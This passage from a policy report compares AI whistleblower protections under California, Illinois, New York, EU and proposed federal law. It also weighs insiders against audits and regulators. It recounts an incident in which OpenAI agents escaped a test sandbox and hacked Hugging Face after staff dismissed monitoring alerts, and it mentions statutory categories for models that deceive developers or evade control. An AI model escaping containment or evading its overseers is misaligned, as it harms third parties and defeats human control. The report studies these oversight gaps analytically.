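The bigger problem is that the sample contains only famous people who succeeded in getting their information out. Suppose that 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 300 of them suffer retaliation. If 4% of those 300 become famous, but only 1% of the other 700 do, a list of famous cases will have 12 people who suffered retaliation and 7 who didn't. The retaliation rate on the list is 63%, while the true rate is 30%. Retaliation makes a better news story, so the sample probably overstates the rate, but nobody knows by how much. It could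 also understate the rate if companies silence some people so thoroughly that no reporter hears of them.

The same problem affects the finding that only four people (13%) sought anonymity. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, someone who stays anonymous rarely becomes a famous whistleblower. All four kept their names secret at first, but two later lost their anonymity. Those two had leaked government secrets, so their experience is a poor guide for an employee of an AI company.

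Above all, the engineer can't estimate from the sample how likely a disclosure is to work. That would require cases where someone reported a danger and nothing happened, and cases where people knew of a danger and kept quiet. Few of these become public.

AIWI's collection of technology cases has the same weakness in a stronger form. AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases and concentrated on those about AI safety or frontier developers. By April 2026 it had published the 16 anonymous cases and six with names:

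| Whistleblower | Company | Route | Effects that AIWI lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson | Google | Inside, then outside | End of the censored search engine; scrutiny |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Inside, then outside | Changes to internal policy and structure; scrutiny |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Inside, then outside | Recall of 2 million vehicles; scrutiny |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Inside, then outside | Changes to the product |
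| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Outside only | Influence on EU and British law; scrutiny |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Outside only | Influence on policy, including SB 53; scrutiny |

Haugen disclosed internal documents as evidence that Facebook knew its products caused harm and hid it. When AIWI announced the collection, it said that the six people in it had tried internal channels first, but its entries for Haugen and Kokotajlo list only outside channels.

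The announcement also claims that every named case led to some change at the company, but AIWI counts more scrutiny from the public or regulators as an effect on the company. AIWI worked from public information, and any case that reaches the newspapers brings scrutiny, so a result of 100% was almost guaranteed.

A stricter test would be whether the company changed its behavior. Four of the entries list such a change, and Kokotajlo's case is a fifth because OpenAI dropped the exit terms he had refused to sign. AIWI lists none for Haugen, whose influence was on legislation. Five out of six is still a high rate, but in some of these cases the whistleblower was only one of several pressures on the company. AIWI also invited the whistleblowers to review its accounts but did not contact the companies, which might have disputed some of the credit.

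Going by its description, AIWI didn't choose the six cases for their success. But a search of public sources will miss an employee who wrote to a regulator, heard nothing and gave up. If there were 50 such people in addition to the six in the table, five successes would be a rate of about 9%. There may be far fewer such people, or far more. The cases show that one employee can change what a large company does, but they can't be used to estimate the chance of success.

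### Legal and financial help

An engineer who wants advice can turn to AIWI, whose Third Opinion service lets insiders clarify a concern anonymously. AIWI's Contact Hub connects people with lawyers who know whistleblowing law and work for free, and lists organisations that give grants towards legal costs. One of its partners, The Signals Network, recommends getting legal advice as early as possible, whether or not a person plans to give their name.

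The engineer needs advice from both a lawyer and an independent expert. The lawyer can say whether a disclosure would be safe, but probably can't judge whether six days is a dangerously short test. The expert can help with that, and might catch a mistake before it becomes public. Asking an expert gives some of the benefit of consulting colleagues, with less risk that a manager hears about it. Beri and Baker want any future government office for AI whistleblowers to offer similar guidance, including to people who aren't sure they have seen a violation.

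Early help may also matter for whistleblowers' health. Beri and Baker cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues in which 13 of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry reported stress-related problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. People in that state have to make difficult decisions about documents, deadlines and contracts.

AIWI knows of legal support in only three of its six named cases, though it thinks the real number is higher. Financial support remains the weakest part of the help available to whistleblowers. A grant can pay for a lawyer, but it doesn't replace a salary or unvested shares. Krupski's two legal victories brought him about £10,000 in compensation, which wouldn't support an unemployed engineer for long.

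## What the law protects

Most American whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct. Stopping safety tests after six days may be legal, so the engineer may not be protected for reporting it. Even a much clearer danger can be legal. LawAI describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that its model, with a little coaxing, gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If no law forbids releasing the model, California's general whistleblower statute wouldn't protect a tester who warned the government.

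A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to punish the employee for making it. The employer might still punish the employee, who then has to sue or complain to an agency. The employee therefore has to guess, before speaking, whether a judge would consider the disclosure protected.

### California's general law and secrecy

California matters most because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Its general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*), protects employees who report to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of a statute or regulation, so they are still protected if they make an honest and reasonable mistake. The statute also protects people who report problems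 as part of their job, as a safety tester might.

The statute doesn't protect revealing trade secrets, according to a summary by Legalfina. A trade secret is information that has economic value because a company keeps it from others. A testing method could easily qualify, but the fact that tests lasted six days probably doesn't, since a rival would gain little from knowing it.

A federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, partly solves this problem. Under the text in GovInfo's *Title 18*, nobody is liable under trade-secret law for a disclosure that meets two conditions:

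- They make it in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer.
- They make it solely to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law".

The second condition leaves the original gap open, because someone who reports a danger that breaks no law isn't reporting a suspected violation. The immunity also covers only lawsuits and prosecutions over trade secrets, and doesn't stop the company from firing the person who made the report.

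Amendment text from the Senate Judiciary Committee requires employers to include notice of the immunity in any contract about confidential information, though a reference to a separate policy document is enough. Grimes recounts in *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* that the first person to receive the immunity from a court was a manager who had given company secrets to her attorney and had already lost her job.

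Non-disclosure agreements cover far more than trade secrets. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights, although a judge may refuse to enforce an agreement that would silence a legitimate whistleblower. Employees can't know in advance what a judge will decide, and LawAI notes that even an agreement a court might reject can be a powerful deterrent. OpenAI's old exit terms deterred people partly through this uncertainty. A statute that forbids agreements silencing whistleblowers gives employees much more certainty than relying on a judge's decision.

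### SB 53 and catastrophic risk

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer that breaks its own safety framework violates state law, so any employee can report the breach under section 1102.5. The act also protects some employees who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law.

Reports of a legal danger have to meet a demanding standard. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

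- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These limits exclude some very serious dangers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large it is, and neither do hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. But the act sets no minimum probability, so a 1% chance of a million deaths could qualify if a court considered it material.

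Only a "covered employee" can use this part of the law. The term means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities almost certainly qualifies, but someone in Jacob Coxon's old job, who trains models to be more capable, might not. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition probably includes most employees whose work relates to safety, but a court could read it more narrowly.

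Contractors don't qualify. A California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the late changes to the bill. This is a significant gap because companies often use contractors to test models. Staff of outside evaluation groups don't qualify either, although they may see the same problems.

The engineer may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. It's unclear whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress, so someone who wrote to two senators, as Shane Jones did, might not be protected.

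Large developers must also run a channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The quarterly reports to officers and directors needn't go to anyone the employee has accused. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An engineer with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified them and retaliated. The Institute for Law & AI adds that nothing explicitly forbids companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

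The rules on evidence are more favourable to employees. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This burden could matter a lot when a company blames a dismissal on a breach of trust, for example. A judge can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's behaviour would frighten other employees into silence.

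The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 in under 11 minutes. Damages from a lawsuit are probably a stronger deterrent.

SB 53 also limits secrecy agreements by barring developers from entering into or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. A company that adopted OpenAI's old exit terms today could not lawfully use them to stop such an employee from going to the attorney general. The terms might still stop a former employee from criticising the company in public, since the act does not protect public disclosures.

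From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports without identifying the employees. These summaries should give outsiders their first official evidence of how much employees use the law.

### Illinois and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its whistleblower section closely follows California's, with the same definition of a covered employee, the same thresholds and a similar anonymous channel. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers won't have to publish and follow a safety framework until January 1, 2028. So a developer that breaks a promise about testing during 2027 probably won't violate Illinois law. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the clause that penalises companies for breaking their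 own frameworks has no delayed start date.

Illinois already had a broader rule for employees in every industry. The Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited* protects someone who reports to a government agency with a good-faith belief that the employer's conduct "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The conduct doesn't have to be illegal, threaten 50 people or involve a particular type of weapon. National Law Review notes that Illinois courts had not yet defined "good faith belief", but that an honest belief might be enough. That would be easier to show than reasonable cause.

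The RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, included an AI-specific whistleblower protection for employees, contractors and corporate officers, but amendments in March 2026 removed it before it took effect, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

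New York's general whistleblower law is unusually broad, so engineers there have lost less than this suggests. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers former employees and individual contractors. It protects reports of illegal conduct and of any activity that the person reasonably believes poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, including reports made to members of Congress and state legislators.

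The New York law also protects people who refuse to take part in a dangerous activity. An engineer who refused to approve the shortened tests could have a legal claim if the company punished them, even if the launch broke no rule. California's general law protects a refusal only when taking part would be illegal.

The law normally protects employees who go to an official only if they have first told a supervisor and given the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The engineer could skip this step if the danger was serious and imminent, or if the supervisor already knew and wasn't going to act. Here, the manager had stopped the tests and so knew about them.

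An employee who wins a retaliation case in New York can get their job back, lost pay and legal costs. A court may add punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful or malicious. It may also order an employee to pay the employer's legal costs if the claim had no basis in law or fact, which is a reason to consult a lawyer before suing.

### Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many areas. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act itself, from August 2, 2026. The AI Office's anonymous tool for reporting such breaches opened in November 2025, about eight months before the directive explicitly covered those reports.

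The directive protects far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a whistleblower's report. The Institute for Law & AI thinks California's failure to protect relatives matters in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

European law also protects some disclosures to the press. A person can go public if they have reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that a breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that officials would be unlikely to deal with it. Employers can't use a contract to remove these rights.

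Like California's general statute, the directive mostly concerns breaches of law. This limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act imposes broader duties on companies. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce systemic risks. An engineer could reasonably argue that six days of testing failed to meet those duties, whatever the company had promised.

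But the directive works through national law, so an engineer in San Francisco could report to the AI Office but probably couldn't rely on the directive if the company then fired them. Google DeepMind's London staff work under British law, which separately protects people who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger isn't illegal.

### The federal bill

No federal statute protects AI employees in particular. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to change that. According to Legal 500, it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report either of two things:

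- A security vulnerability is a weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, including a foreign power.
- An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law on developing or using AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public.

The bill's definition of an AI violation would close most of the gap, because it includes dangers that break no law. Sayidali and colleagues apply the definition to the models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment and reached Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen the escape and warned the government, it's unclear whether existing law would have protected them. The bill's standard of a "substantial and specific" danger has applied to federal employees for decades, and courts haven't required a catastrophe to meet it.

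Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court. They could get their job back, twice the pay they had lost, and compensation for other damage. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration, which would keep the dispute out of public view.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on November 5. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither measure passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

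The main criticism of the bill comes from its supporters. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal so far but think it misses some of the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. They would close the gaps with methods that other federal whistleblower laws already use. LawAI wants any federal law to create a hotline or a designated office, preferably in an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI. Such a channel seems at least as important as the wording of the protection, because officials can do little with a confidential warning they don't understand.

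### The engineer's report under each law

In this hypothetical case, the engineer confidentially tells a state attorney general, or the AI Office in Europe, in January 2027 that the tests stopped after six days. The company's published safety framework promised eight weeks of testing in one version of the case and only testing appropriate to the risk in the other. Each row of the table assumes that the engineer works where the law in that row applies and reasonably believes what they report.

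| Law | Framework promised eight weeks | Framework made no such promise |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Protected, because the company broke SB 53 | Not protected |
| SB 53 | Protected | Protected only for a catastrophic risk |
| Federal trade-secret immunity | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Illinois AI law | Probably protected only for a catastrophic risk until 2028 | Protected only for a catastrophic risk |
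| Illinois general law | Protected for a substantial and specific danger | Protected for a substantial and specific danger |
| New York general law | Protected, because the company broke the RAISE Act | Protected for a substantial and specific danger |
| EU directive | Protected | Protected if the short tests may breach the AI Act |
| Federal bill, if it passes | Protected for a substantial and specific danger | Protected for a substantial and specific danger |

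For an engineer in California, the wording of the company's framework matters a lot. If the company promised eight weeks in it, the engineer only has to describe what happened. Engineers have some protection even if they turn out to be wrong, for example because the company had already changed its framework. A company has 30 days to publish such a change, so an engineer could easily not know about it.

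Without the promise, the engineer has to show reasonable grounds for fearing a catastrophe. That is difficult because the missing tests might have provided the evidence. Even the broader standard in Illinois and New York requires a *specific* danger, and the dangers of an untested model are mostly unknown. Federal courts applying similar wording to government employees consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. The engineer would have a much stronger case if the six days of tests had already produced a worrying result.

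An engineer in Illinois or New York could be protected from dismissal but still open to a lawsuit. State law might protect a report of a danger that breaks no law, while the federal trade-secret immunity wouldn't apply because nobody suspected a violation. The engineer could reduce this risk by saying how long the tests lasted but not how they worked.

Protection also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the report. If the company broke its promise, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If it made no promise, a covered employee's report could still be fully protected, but the Institute for Law & AI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene. None of the American laws in the table would protect the engineer for calling a journalist instead.

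### How broad should protection be?

People who favour narrow protection worry about trade secrets, with good reason. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Some disclosures are also dangerous in themselves. For example, a public account of exactly how a model helps make a pathogen could help someone make one.

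These arguments are strong against protecting every disclosure to the public, but much weaker against protecting confidential reports to officials, who don't compete with the company and can keep a dangerous detail secret. California already exempts employees' reports from its public records law. Lawmakers can therefore protect a wide range of concerns while limiting who may receive them. The EU does roughly this by setting extra conditions for going to the press.

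A high threshold also excludes cases that most people would want an official to hear about. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides excellent guidance on building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. SB 53's definition doesn't include explosives among its weapons, so a covered employee couldn't rely on that part of the law even if hundreds of people might die. The threshold of 50 casualties is also hard to apply, because nobody can say before a disaster whether it will injure 40 people or 60, and a cautious employee may say nothing.

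The best argument for a high threshold is probably that a low one would produce many mistaken reports. A small office could spend months on complaints from people who had only lost an argument with their manager. But a mistaken report to an official usually just takes up some staff time, while a mistaken leak can't be undone, so the unilateralist's curse is less worrying for confidential reports. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, recommend a secure government hotline with procedures for sharing and acting on what it receives. This would help filter out mistaken reports.

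Bullock and Arnold also warned California against a law that would protect employees who report lawful but dangerous conduct only if the conduct violated the company's own policies. Such a law would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, because each new promise would give employees more to report. SB 53 avoids the worst of this problem by also covering catastrophic risks. But for lesser dangers, an engineer's protection in California still depends largely on what the company chose to promise, and a company that makes a specific promise risks a penalty that a rival with vaguer policies avoids.

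Customers and investors may still want specific promises, so companies won't necessarily make their frameworks vague. A broader danger standard would at least stop a company from reducing its employees' protection by rewording its framework.

### Rewards

At best, protection from retaliation returns whistleblowers to the position they were in before they reported, and many don't get even that. One proposal would pay AI whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. The SEC already pays rewards in this range when penalties exceed $1 million. The federal AI bill includes no rewards.

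A large reward could compensate someone for losing a career or unvested shares. But the penalties in existing AI laws are too low to fund such a reward. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the reward would be between $100,000 and $300,000, far less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. If lawmakers also copied the SEC's threshold, reporting a single violation would earn nothing, because the penalty can't exceed $1 million.

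Other laws could sometimes produce a bigger reward. If the company lied to investors about its tests, the SEC's scheme might apply. If it lied to a government customer to get paid, the engineer might be able to sue under the False Claims Act, which, according to Legal 500, lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and share the money recovered. But both require fraud, and the company may have told everyone the truth about its six days of tests.

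In that case there is no penalty, so a reward of 30% of the penalty would be zero. Rewards would therefore do least for people who report dangers that break no law, who also have the weakest protection. They might also draw attention away from such dangers, since an employee who knew about a minor reporting violation and a frightening but legal test result would be paid only for reporting the violation. A fund that replaced whistleblowers' lost income wouldn't have this problem, because it could pay them whether or not the company had broken a law.

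## How individual action compares with institutional safeguards

If the engineer says nothing because speaking up seems too risky, institutional safeguards might still catch the shortened tests. The company has a safety framework, outside evaluators may examine the model, and from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year. If these safeguards worked well enough, any one employee's decision would matter much less.

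### Who can stop a release

Most of the safeguards produce information, and very few let anyone outside the company hold back a model:

| Safeguard | Rules as of December 2026 | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish and follow one in California now, in New York from January 2027 and in Illinois from January 2028 | The company's managers or board |
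| Outside testing | Voluntary in the United States, on terms the company agrees with its testers | The company, if it accepts the testers' advice |
| Incident reports | Due within 15 days in California, and within 72 hours in New York from January 2027 | Nobody |
| Illinois audits | Due every year from 2028 | Nobody |
| The EU's AI Office | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | The office, which can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe |

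American state law regulates how a company decides to launch a model but leaves the decision to the company. In Illinois, for example, a developer will have to describe in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. If the developer doesn't follow its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty, but probably only after the launch.

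California considered a stronger safeguard in SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts that critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, and that SB 53 left it out. Brookings describes SB 53, which became law, as relying on transparency and disclosure, with no controls or limits on what models can do.

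The federal government has shown that it can restrict a model. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them around the end of June after a standoff with the company. But export controls are a trade power. They don't set how long a company must test a model, and an engineer has no obvious way to trigger them.

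The Illinois audits will come closest to checking the engineer's complaint. An independent auditor will examine whether the developer complied with its framework. The state's emergency agency and attorney general will get the full report, and the public will get a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

It's unclear who can do these audits. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do them, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the law describes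 a profession that doesn't exist.

The sponsor is probably right about specific promises and TechNet about vague ones. If a company promised eight weeks of tests in its framework, any competent auditor can see from the dates that they lasted six days. If it promised testing appropriate to the risk, the auditor has to decide what was appropriate, and the field has no agreed answer. An annual audit is also slow. If managers cut tests short in January and the auditor reports in December, the company may have released several more models by then.

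### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best test so far of how these safeguards perform. The events, in order, were:

1. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw AI agents reaching the internet from a test environment that was supposed to keep them off it.
2. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop.
3. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
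4. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, without knowing whose agents were responsible.
5. On July 21, OpenAI announced that they were its own.
6. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report that revealed the warnings in May and June.

The security team at Hugging Face, the victim, contributed the most. A victim has a strong incentive to investigate and doesn't need to protect the developer. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its staff had also noticed unusual activity, but that Hugging Face had already stopped the agents and begun containment when the two companies' teams made contact.

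OpenAI's safety framework seems to have mattered mainly after the incident, when the company promised to use it in a review with a board committee. During the test, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. That is a reasonable way to find a model's limits, but it makes it much more important to contain the test.

The delay in responding to the warnings is harder to excuse. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) quotes the company as accepting that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The caveat about hindsight is fair, since staff who stopped a test at every alert would never finish one, but by June 27 there had been two signs of the same problem in a month.

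Outside testers also arrived late. OpenAI asked METR and another evaluation group, Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew and when. They could study the agents but not the company's decision to let the test continue, and that decision is the part most like the engineer's complaint.

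Incident reporting contributed nothing. An official at California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, which published Pho's article, that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law covers a short list of incidents, most of which require death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not when this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. A hacking test arguably isn't designed to bring out deception, so the law may allow a different reading from the official's.

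An earlier draft of the bill might have covered the hack. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late changes narrowed some incident categories to incidents that actually result in harm. Europe may have a similar gap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the hack, because OpenAI kept it for internal research.

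OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents while companies train or evaluate models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Lawmakers do not appear to have added this requirement yet. State attorneys general acted faster, using powers they already had. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and those in other states asked the company to preserve documents.

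The break-in came to light without a whistleblower, and there is no sign that one tried to prevent it. The people who could have prevented it already had the facts in May and June. A simple rule might have helped more than a law or a brave employee. For example, OpenAI could have required any test to stop when a model unexpectedly reached the internet, and to restart only after someone outside the testing team approved. But someone would still have had to notice the problem and apply the rule.

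### Facts that only insiders could supply

Hugging Face could see intruders on its own servers, but when an AI company skips a test, no one outside is harmed until something goes wrong, so outsiders have little chance to notice. That is why the public learned from insiders about OpenAI's shortened tests in 2025 and about Meta's rules for chatbots and children.

Promises about resources are just as hard to check from outside. When OpenAI created its Superalignment team, it pledged the team 20% of its computing power. After resigning in May 2024, the team's co-lead, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" to do crucial research, as Lawfare recounts. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had also decimated the wider group of researchers working on catastrophic risks. An outsider could have counted some of those departures from public profiles,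 but could hardly have known how much computing power the team got.

In 2024, Leike had no obvious way to report a broken pledge except by posting about it online. This gap has partly closed, because California would now hold a large developer to such a pledge if it appeared in the developer's safety framework, though probably not if it appeared only in a blog post.

Companies sometimes publish embarrassing facts themselves, as OpenAI did with the ignored warnings. But by then the victim of the break-in had been talking about it for six weeks, and officials were asking for documents. A company that cut a test short would face no similar pressure to announce it.

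### The two kinds of safeguard side by side

| | Individual action | Institutional safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Early and first-hand, but narrow | Broad, if the company cooperates or the law compels it |
| Speed | Hours or days | Anything from seconds to a year |
| Independence | Mixed | Mixed for paid auditors, better for regulators |
| Power to stop a release | Small, unless the person is hard to replace | Strong inside the company and in the EU, weak elsewhere |
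| Durability | Poor | Good for laws, doubtful for company promises |
| Cost to the person | Often high | Low |
| Correction of mistaken alarms | Good inside the company, poor after a leak | Usually good, but slow |

**Access to information.** The engineer knew that the tests had stopped before anyone wrote it in a report. But an auditor could ask every team for its records and find out whether another team had done equivalent tests, which the engineer can't easily do. The records may mislead the auditor too. Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, said that the evaluations companies publish may not represent how they use models internally, where safeguards are sometimes off (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

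The public learned about OpenAI's June 27 alert 60 days later, whereas an employee could have told someone outside the company the same afternoon. Automatic safeguards can be even faster, and OpenAI's monitoring tool worked in June. The delay came from the people who had to decide what the alert meant.

Employees, auditors and state officials are not fully independent, but their biases differ, which is a good reason to want more than one of them. An employee with equity gains from a successful launch, and one who has fallen out with a manager may want revenge. An auditor whom the developer pays would like to be hired again. A state official has none of these conflicts but may answer to a governor who wants AI companies to stay in the state.

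**Power to stop a release.** An individual can refuse to sign off on a release, but managers can usually find someone else who will. Executives can cancel a launch quickly. OpenAI canceled one around the start of October after a new Astra model failed the company's own safety tests. However, executives also have the most to gain from launching.

A warning from an employee lasts about as long as people remember it. Institutions are supposed to outlast the people in them, but a company's promise may last only as long as the people who care about it stay. OpenAI, for example, dissolved its Superalignment team almost as soon as the team's leaders left. A law is harder to get rid of, though legislators can weaken one before it takes effect, as New York's legislators did.

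Whistleblowers often lose their jobs or damage their careers, while an auditor who reports the same breach has done the work the company paid for. This is probably the strongest argument for institutions, because a safeguard that depends on people making large sacrifices will fail whenever nobody is willing to make them.

**Correction of mistaken alarms.** A regulator can hear the company's side before acting, and a manager can explain to the engineer what another team has done, but nobody can take back a leaked document. Institutions can also wrongly decide that nothing needs reporting, and that kind of mistake lasts. Under California's threshold, another hack like July's would presumably not require a report either, until someone changes the law.

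### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Nobody has enough AI cases to measure which kind of safeguard finds more problems. There is much better evidence on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and worked out who had brought them to light. Among the groups they compared were:

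| Who revealed the fraud | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators and similar bodies | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |

Auditors had a legal right to see the books but still revealed fewer frauds than employees did, which suggests that the Illinois audits may not make insiders unnecessary. The figures somewhat understate the effect of auditors, though, because the prospect of an audit deters some frauds, and those never appear in the data. Employees also revealed well under half of the frauds.

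Financial rewards seem to have made employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where employees can often sue on the government's behalf and share what it recovers, they revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such lawsuits weren't available. The gap is large, though health care may differ in other ways.

The SEC's whistleblower programme combines individual action with institutional safeguards, since employees supply facts and the agency supplies investigators, legal powers and a reward. According to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, or roughly $300 million a year. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the state would have to impose the maximum penalty 4,000 times to collect $4 billion.

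The $4 billion shows that tips can lead to very large cases, but not how much the programme added, because the SEC might have caught some of the companies anyway. The figure also partly reflects how much money there is in financial fraud.

The finding about access probably applies to AI as well. Employees learn of problems through their work, while auditors and regulators have to search for them. Employees' advantage may be even greater at a frontier developer, because much of the relevant work happens on models that nobody outside the company has used.

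Timing carries over much less well. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 famous whistleblowers, the wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of cases. Where they knew when it ended, it had typically lasted about three years. Suppose that insiders, auditors and journalists together have a 5% chance each month of exposing a problem. They would have an 84% chance of exposing it within three years, but only about a 10% chance within two months. OpenAI had a little under two months between the first sign that its agents were getting out and Hugging Face's announcement.

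Exposing an accounting fraud can limit the damage even after it has run for years. A dangerous AI model may cause no harm for months and then cause a disaster in a day, and if its developer has published the weights, nobody can recall it. AI therefore needs safeguards that work before any harm occurs, whereas a system designed for fraud mostly punishes people afterwards.

Fraud is illegal, so the SEC can enforce the law when it gets a good tip, but an official who gets an equally good tip about AI testing may have no rule to enforce.

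### David Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier models and led work on the Preparedness Framework, according to C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI*. In an October essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's institutional safeguards weren't enough.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that failures become more serious as models become more capable. He praised his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but thought the company was moving too fast from one launch to the next. He wanted "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to a Bloomberg report carried in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

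A former OpenAI employee took nuclear power plants as his model. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes him as wanting "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that an inevitable human error doesn't lead to disaster. He also gave busy airports as an example, and thought AI companies should learn from people who already do this kind of work.

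Redundant safeguards work best when they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous failure in ten, and they fail independently, only one failure in 1,000 gets past all three. But if a rushed launch weakens all of them so that each misses half, one failure in eight gets past all three. A company can therefore have many safeguards and still be poorly protected if one executive can rush all of them.

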